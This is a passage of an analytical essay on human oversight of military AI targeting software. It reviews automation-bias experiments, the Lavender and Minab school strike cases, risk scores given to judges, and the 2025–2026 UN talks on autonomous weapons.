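An army could start checking whether its operators really take part in the reasoning by looking at the information they receive. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have access to the sources a system used, in a form people can understand, and an account of why it suggests a target. The account must do more than cite a feature. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Creaminess is a reason to eat the banana, but not to prefer it to the pear. "Matches the profile of a tank" likewise does not explain why to attack this tank, or why now. Operators may also need facts that the system does not have, such as the news about the relief column.

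The time available to an operator must be measured from when they learn something relevant to when they can last act on it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who was looking down, could brake throughout, but by the time of the warning, braking could do almost nothing.

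Operators need real alternatives, including waiting, asking for another look and not attacking. A choice of three targets is not enough if the screen has no option to attack none of them. Operators also need the authority to refuse. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation to a superior, the procedure pushes people towards approval. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power and lack of courage among the ways human oversight fails. A review could usefully check what happened to the last operator who refused.

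The most direct test is whether the outcome would differ if the operator reasoned differently. This requires that the operator's conclusion depend on the facts and that the outcome depend on the conclusion. Trainers could check the first requirement with an exercise of 100 recommendations, 10 of them deliberately wrong. An operator who approves all 100 fails, as does one who refuses 10 at random and so catches, on average, only one of the wrong ones. An operator who refuses eight of the wrong ones and two of the sound ones is clearly responding to the facts.

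A high approval rate proves little on its own, because a careful operator will approve nearly everything if the software is right 98 times out of 100.

For the second part, the army would have to check what happened after operators refused strikes in real operations. If another officer routinely approved the same strike a few minutes later, the operator's reasoning, even if it was good, would have made no difference to who was attacked.

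## What evidence shows about people who approve machine decisions

Researchers can test whether people really judge a machine's recommendations by making some of them wrong and counting how often people accept the wrong ones. People show automation bias when they accept bad advice because they trust the machine too much, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because they trust it too little. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found less automation bias than expected by critics of military software, who worry mostly about that error.

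### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to classify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets were told to check the wings and tail against a guide and had seven or ten seconds per picture. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

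In the easier rounds, cadets could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The researchers suspect that military training explains the difference, but they can't prove it because they did not assign anyone to be trained. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, which gave the civilians a good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but perhaps not for every difference between the groups.

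Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. If each cadet did five easy rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 such rounds. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly every round with AI advice, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet. If a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, the round may have been counted as a rejection of correct advice.

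An Australian experiment found no sign that officer cadets deferred to software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 cadets in charge of a simulated gun. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated recognition software's output, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

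The cadets seem to have relied on their own judgement, which was not very reliable. In one set of clips, they made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle. A correct label could have helped them, but they apparently ignored it. The researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, which may have made them more sceptical than soldiers would be of software their army had just bought. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

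The largest of these studies used a replica of a real targeting system. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls this a single study with clear limitations.

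That result counts against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines, but it doesn't show that they examine targets carefully. Comparing approval rates shows which source people trust more, but someone could be wary of software, trust a human analyst completely, and still miss a bad target proposed by either. The extra detail may have led participants to think harder, as claimed in the study's abstract, or it may just have reassured them.

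### When people cannot check the advice

People deferred much more in an experiment that gave them nothing to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people sets of eight photographs, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike to make them take the task seriously, according to UC Merced, where most of the team worked.

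The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46%. So they used some judgement of their own, but they would have been much more accurate if they had ignored the robot.

The participants who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answers, averaging 49 out of 100 for confidence, against 66 for those who held firm. It is sensible to ask for a second opinion when unsure, but they mistakenly assumed that the robot knew better, without having been told how often it had been wrong. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give in.

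This may explain much of the difference between the experiments. The West Point cadets could compare a wing with a guide, and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. An officer who receives the coordinates of a building may be in a similar position, since a satellite picture rarely shows who is inside or whether the intelligence about them is right. Holbrook's experiment did not imitate real military procedures, though, and a real officer could ask an analyst for evidence.

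### Patriot and the Vincennes

Real accidents also show both failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The army had already taught its crews to rely on the machine, so it would be unfair to blame the failure entirely on the psychology of the operators on duty.

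In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, who had the final say, rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### How long officers looked at targets in Gaza

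Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected members of armed groups, became the best-known example of rapid approval. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war and that, according to press reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

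The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement reproduced by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts use to verify targets, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. But neither source specifies how long an assessment takes, and an officer could complete one in 20 seconds if the procedure allowed it.

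Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators approved names within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. If so, commanders made the important decisions before any operator saw a name.

The same may be true of civilian harm. A former Israeli military legal adviser, quoted in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level member of Hamas in the Gaza war. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. If Breaking the Silence is right, even an officer who studied each target for an hour would have approved many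 strikes that the earlier limit would have ruled out.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, and most of the dead were children. Air Force Times reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. The school had its own website, and satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016.

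American forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software supplied by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target the AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

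That is a target every 86 seconds. We can't infer from the pace alone how long anyone spent on the school, because many people were working at once and analysts had prepared large target lists before the war.

Press accounts of the software's part in the strike conflict:

- In March, sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with the people who had compiled the target lists. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.
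- Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the US headquarters running the war. It reportedly found that old maps did not show the school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.
- The Los Angeles Times reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's computer systems were not connected.
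- In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon's own findings could settle some of this. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials would hold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

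David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. If he is right, that person approved an attack on a school even though others had the information to prevent it. An analyst had seen the changes, and anyone could have found the website. Whether this was also a case of automation bias depends on what the screen showed, how long the person had to decide, and whether they could have asked for newer pictures.

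The military may not be able to answer such questions even about its own strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson, asked about an earlier attack, said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. Without a record of which strikes used AI, a military cannot compare how its officers treat recommendations from software with how they treat those from analysts.

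### Judges who see a risk score

Judges usually have more time than a missile crew, and they can question the person they may detain. Some American courts give judges a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The judge saw the score and its recommendation in randomly chosen cases but not in the others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and decisions made by the algorithm alone would have been worse than the judge's.

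The algorithm did not improve the judge's decisions, and it would have made worse decisions without the judge. However, this was only one county, and the accuracy of bail decisions is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have returned to court if released.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent crimes. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but judges did not always follow them. There was no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending overall, partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose age gave them high risk scores.

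If the only aim is to predict crime, these judges did worse by overriding the score. But a sentence also has to reflect blame, which the score did not measure, and many people think a 19-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old who has done the same thing. A judge who departs from the score for this reason is doing the kind of reasoning that supporters of human control want, even if the predictions are less accurate.

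Judges may also stop paying attention to a risk tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to such a tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. A trial of a few months could therefore be misleading about how judges will use a tool years later.

The same work describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on it. The participants were members of the public, not judges, so the experiment is better evidence of how a score affects people than of what happens in court.

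Language models raise a harder problem, because they can supply an argument as well as a number. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, while the judges were swayed by the portrait and did not follow precedent. But the model decided the case itself, so the experiment did not test whether judges would notice a flaw in a well-written draft. To test that, researchers would have to give judges flawed drafts, as Kahn and colleagues did with pictures of aircraft.

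### What helps people judge for themselves

The participants at West Point and in Holbrook's experiment all decided before seeing the machine's answer, which made them form a view of their own. Deciding first was clearly not enough of a safeguard in Holbrook's experiment, where participants dropped most of the answers that the robot disputed. Neither study can show how much it helped, because neither compared these participants with people who saw the machine's answer first.

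Giving people more time to decide has a similar limitation. Horowitz and Kahn, citing earlier research, treat it as well established that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. But Holbrook's participants could study the last photograph for as long as they liked, and the missing symbol did not reappear. Extra time does little for an officer who can't use it to get new information, for example by requesting a new satellite image or telephoning someone near the building.

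The evidence on training is encouraging but weak. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, accepted less bad advice than civilians did. But once Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group people belonged to, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who accepted bad advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most were better balanced. An afternoon of training might therefore make operators more confident without making them more careful.

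Telling people how well a system has been tested can change their behaviour. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that an adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when they were told it was still being tested. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison with civilians. The adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The researchers count the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and in real life it probably would be, but the cadets were trusting a description, and a misleading assurance from a manufacturer might have had the same effect.

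Explanations can also help or mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a target list, this suggests showing officers the original intelligence and its date, and asking them to confirm from another source what each building is now used for.

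More accurate software makes it harder for the approver to notice mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After 500 good recommendations, few people expect the next recommended target to be a school. The exercises with deliberate errors described in the previous section could keep operators alert and would show commanders which operators had stopped checking.

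### If approval is often empty

Some researchers doubt that human oversight is worth much, but the Dane County judge did better than the algorithm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore goes too far when it states, as a general claim, that people are not able to increase the accuracy of AI systems. Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because it counts every error equally.

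Whether an approver is useful depends on the function as well as on the person's error rate. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are not. An officer refuses 30 of the unlawful ones and, by mistake, 60 of the lawful ones. This reduces accuracy from 95% to 92% but cuts the number of unlawful strikes from 50 to 20. Most people would want to keep that officer, but they might not want the same officer in charge of missile defence, where refusing to fire at 60 real missiles could sink the ship.

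An approver who catches no errors does harm if everyone believes that someone is checking. The arrangement can also weaken the approver's sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a simulated drone task in which participants who had no real choice felt less responsible than those who had one. The participants were novices and nothing real was at stake, but soldiers would probably feel much the same about a button they were expected to press.

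Armies could improve human participation in these decisions, but the number of targets limits how much. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If a proper review takes two hours, the human-led process needs 200 hours of review a year. The AI system needs 100 hours a day, or about 13 officers each working an eight-hour shift. An army without that many officers could limit the software to as many recommendations as its officers can examine, but it would give up much of the speed that made the software attractive.

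Shereshevsky worries more about a danger that would remain even if every recommendation were correct. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. Software removes some of that restraint. An officer who checks only whether each target is lawful could review all 50 carefully and approve them all. To participate better, the officer would also have to ask whether each strike is worth carrying out.

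Tighter parameters leave less to the officer's judgment. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered a rule under which a software-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another that would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. As noted earlier, fixed thresholds don't allow one case to be weighed against another, but they would stop a tired officer from approving the worst strikes.

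A limit on the age of targeting information might have saved the school in Minab. If press accounts are right, the maps were about a decade out of date. Software could have blocked any target if nobody had confirmed in the past year what the site was used for, whether a person or a program had put it on the list. This would not have required anyone to be unusually alert that morning, although someone would still have had to check how each site was used.

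Using less automation is a less certain remedy. If analysts put the school on the list, as some officials say, the same mistake could have happened without Maven. After the strike, Central Command instead expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence and tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could work well if the second program uses different information from the first, such as a school's website. If both use the same old map, the second will not catch errors in the map.

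The case for less automation is strongest when the approver cannot check the recommendation and no limit set in advance can make a mistake unlikely. If such limits exist, an army could acknowledge that the software is in effect selecting the target and restrict it as strictly as an autonomous weapon. American policy does not require this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets. They add that such software has received little policy scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it leaves human judgement intact.

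## How states have drafted the requirement

The best-known national policy on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations may control the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment.

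The directive's requirement for human judgment comes close to the case for active participation, but it doesn't require anyone to reason about each target. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with an exception for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch the weapon.

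The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the Pentagon can revise its directive without any other state's agreement. Diplomats in Geneva have a harder task because they need wording that all 128 parties to the CCW will accept.

### Bans and limits: the ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all others.

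In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for two provisions missing from the experts' draft. The first would prohibit weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or that have a target profile representing people. The quoted phrase resembles wording in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The second provision would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

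Besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, the ICRC gives two other reasons for banning weapons that target people. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. Neither reason depends on how carefully a commander sets limits, so Wood's defence of limits doesn't answer them. Since a criminal gang would not obey a treaty, the ban would have to work by discouraging states and companies from making the weapons at all.

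The ICRC relies heavily on limits for the weapons it would permit. At the experts' final session, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it told delegations that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It also pointed out that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or search time.

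The ICRC could therefore accept an attack that nobody directs from moment to moment, if somebody could foresee its effects. It disagrees with Wood mainly about how narrow the limits must be and whether someone must also supervise the weapon.

### The chair's three questions

In 2025, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the talks, asked delegations whether control must always be direct or can come earlier. He also asked which features of a situation should determine how much control people need, and when.

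Australia, Brazil and France, like Germany, answered that direct control is not always necessary (Varella 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). France gave the fullest account of how earlier control would work. People would exercise it while developing and programming the weapon, and again when setting the rules of engagement and the limits of the mission. France still wanted operators to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use, and thought some situations would call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off when feasible.

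Russia's list of possible controls, which resembled the ICRC's, included limits on target types, duration, area and scale, as well as timely intervention, deactivation and testing in real operational environments. But Russia insisted that each state should choose its own methods. Russia and the ICRC disagree more about whether a treaty should make any of these controls compulsory than about what control consists of.

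The United States described control as only one way of complying with the law, and asked the group to spell out the existing rules and specific measures for following them. It also objected to passages in the chair's background paper that described weapons as distinguishing targets or applying proportionality, because the law binds the person who uses the weapon. Article 36 made a similar objection, although it disagrees with the United States on almost every other point discussed here. Both objections are hard to reconcile with Jensen's suggestion that a machine might one day weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

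Human Rights Watch accepted that "absolute human control is not required" but objected that limits become less useful the earlier people set them. It also doubted that armies would keep to the safe settings they describe. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to argue that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert. Once states had the weapons, they repeatedly used them in cities and towns.

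The comparison casts doubt on Wood's assumption that states act in good faith. It is less convincing when a weapon's hardware enforces the limits, as a very short range does, but most limits are settings that the next crew can change.

Answers about context differed in a similar way. Ireland suggested that a weapon might need less direct control on the open sea than in a town, and more human judgement where its targets are hard to tell apart from civilians. Human Rights Watch wanted the reverse, that the level of control people can exercise should determine where they may use the weapon. In many cases the two approaches lead to the same result. If a commander can foresee every strike in an empty stretch of sea but not in a harbour, both would allow the weapon at sea and keep it out of the harbour. They differ when an army first chooses where it wants to use a weapon and then asks how much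 control is practical there.

Delegations understood even "judgement" and "control" differently. Australia took control to cover design, testing and setting parameters, and judgement to cover commanders' decisions, including whether to use a particular weapon. People could do all of that before launch. South Africa took control to mean direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and judgement to mean the decision about when and how to deploy it. Both delegations could sign a text requiring judgement and control, but only South Africa would take it to require someone to oversee the attack.

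### From the December text to the September report

Under the rolling text that the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025, using these weapons lawfully requires context-appropriate human judgement and control. The text lists measures that states "should" take, most of which are limits that people can set in advance. The main exception is a requirement that a human assess the legal obligations that apply, particularly in view of the effects of identification, selection and engagement. The text does not specify when, so a commander who considered those effects the evening before an attack could meet the requirement, as could an operator who considered them just before each strike.

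The list doesn't require anyone to examine the particular target. Under other parts of the text, states should provide understandable interfaces, train personnel and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which would help anyone who does examine the target.

Delegations revised these provisions several times before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

| Provision in December 2025 | What happened to it in 2026 |
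|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed | It became "control and human judgment" |
| Use and effects must comply with "international law, in particular IHL" | The chair described the adopted standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict" |
| A human in a responsible chain of command assesses legal obligations | The draft still contained this at the start of the final session |
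| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | A proposal at the final session omitted the number of engagements, and several delegations asked for it back |
| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | A provision on mission parameters was still in the text on the last evening |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon | The draft still contained a power to deactivate or neutralise the weapon at the start of the final session |
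| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The July draft dropped the restriction to military objects |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair deleted this on 3 September |

The new word order, "control and human judgment", matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to control. On the second day of the session, Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to link the word to both control and judgment (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. People might instead exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control.

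Britain's argument has merit, since a short battery life limits a weapon whether or not anyone is watching it. But the new phrase makes it easier to argue that software that calls off a strike is itself the required control, and that human judgment ended when someone approved the software.

During the session, the chair also proposed a sentence saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", which largely answered a question he had asked the previous year. Bangladesh worried that the wording would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural. Canada welcomed the flexibility and said that people could take the necessary measures before or during an attack.

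Another proposed edit would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

The air-defence example is a good reason for an exception but a weak reason to reject the whole edit, because an operator can keep the capacity to act without acting constantly. An operator who can recall a munition during a nine-hour search has that capacity even if they never use it. The edit met resistance even though it demanded less than the strong version of meaningful human control. It required only that someone could act on their judgment, not that they had reasoned about each target.

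Delegations also disagreed about how much force the list of measures should have. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It also pointed out that some were already weak because they required only that a user "can" do something. For example, a requirement that a commander can limit a search to one hour would still allow the commander to choose ten.

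The ICRC also wanted the reference to the number of engagements restored because it gives concrete guidance about the scale of an operation. Its omission matters most for weapons that can strike repeatedly.

The ban on making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully was dropped for a different reason. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. He feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal.

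Before joining the consensus on the last evening, Türkiye said for the record that it did not read "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. It understood the provision on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand.

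### "Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"

Under an earlier rolling text, states were to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The drafters removed the clause by December 2025. Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted it restored. By July 2026 the text again included the four words, but as requirements for the weapon's operation and functioning rather than its effects.

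At the final session, Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want both. Australia could accept the clause with a qualifier such as "adequately", according to a United Nations transcript. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, and that engineers use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct a system's data, history and decision logic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "tracing" differently, to mean finding a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it, and a weapon could keep a perfect log of its calculations even if no such person existed.

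The chair kept the disputed terms in his draft of 3 September and added an explanation of what they required, but they were removed within the next day and a half. Human Rights Watch lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the omissions from the adopted report. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The following week, in den Bosch presented the report at a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He described a more modest requirement, that people must be able to understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances.

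That covers part of what the four words required. A commander who understands a weapon's anticipated effects can set sensible limits, so the change may do little harm to control exercised in advance if states take the requirement seriously. But a commander might understand that a weapon is unreliable in fog and launch it anyway. Losing "explainable" is worse for people who take part during the attack. An operator deciding whether to strike a particular tank needs to know why the software proposed it, and a general understanding of the weapon's effects will not provide that.

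### When the data link fails

Supervision also depends on being able to reach the weapon. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the German parliament's researchers, examines when a person's involvement gives effective and legally sufficient control. The researchers accept that people can weigh some matters before using force, but report ethical and legal concerns about decisions that depend on the situation at the time.

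The study has five criteria:

- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring, with an opportunity to step in
- effective means of intervention
- attribution of responsibility

It makes sense to list the opportunity to step in separately from effective means of doing so, because by the time the warning came, the driver of the Uber test car had the opportunity but not the effective means.

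A commander can understand a weapon, predict its behaviour and accept responsibility before launch. Monitoring and intervention usually need a working data link. The study treats weapons without a continuous link, or with a broken one, as a special case.

If an enemy jammer cuts the link to a loitering munition while a crew is supervising it over a road, the operator is no longer on the loop, even though nobody decided that the weapon should operate alone. Its behavior then depends on instructions that someone gave it earlier.

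A munition that loses contact with its operator could abandon its mission and come down in an empty field. This protects civilians but lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. It could instead continue only against a target that a person had already chosen. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons set this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, which were not to select new targets after losing contact. The rule preserves the human choice of target but not the chance to change it, even though a target such as the bus in the ICRC's example may have gone back to carrying civilians.

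The munition could also keep searching within its original limits. This is the option most useful to the army, but it is also the most dangerous for everyone else. In the earlier example of contractors arriving to repair the roads, 9% of the munition's attacks would be wrong after one hour. A supervisor who noticed the contractors at that point could stop the search. If the link had already failed and the munition kept searching, 69% of its attacks would be wrong after six hours.

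The December text would not have prevented this. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could deactivate would still comply if it had a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The text set no deadline for that mechanism, so a six-hour timer might be enough.

A better clause would require the weapon to stop soon after losing contact with its operator, unless the commander had judged the attack lawful even without supervision. If the enemy might cut off contact, an army could then not justify a wide search by promising that an alert operator would supervise it.

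### An instrument of undecided force

The experts' report recommended that the Review Conference endorse its provisions and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria warned beforehand that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and repeated that states should choose their own forms of human control.

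The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but the conference required consensus, so a majority was not enough.

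The delegates instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

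Drafting an instrument goes further than discussion, but uncertainty about its legal force will affect the wording. A government that might accept a strict limit as voluntary guidance may oppose the same sentence if it could become law. At the September session, one paragraph was already dropped because of an argument over "shall" and "should".

The consensus rule also makes it easier to adopt limits set in advance than to require human participation in each attack. Russia and the ICRC both list limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to control a weapon, whereas Singapore resisted even a requirement that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. States may therefore agree more easily that limits are needed than on how tight they should be. The December text sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes.

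## Critical functions in medicine and in the courts

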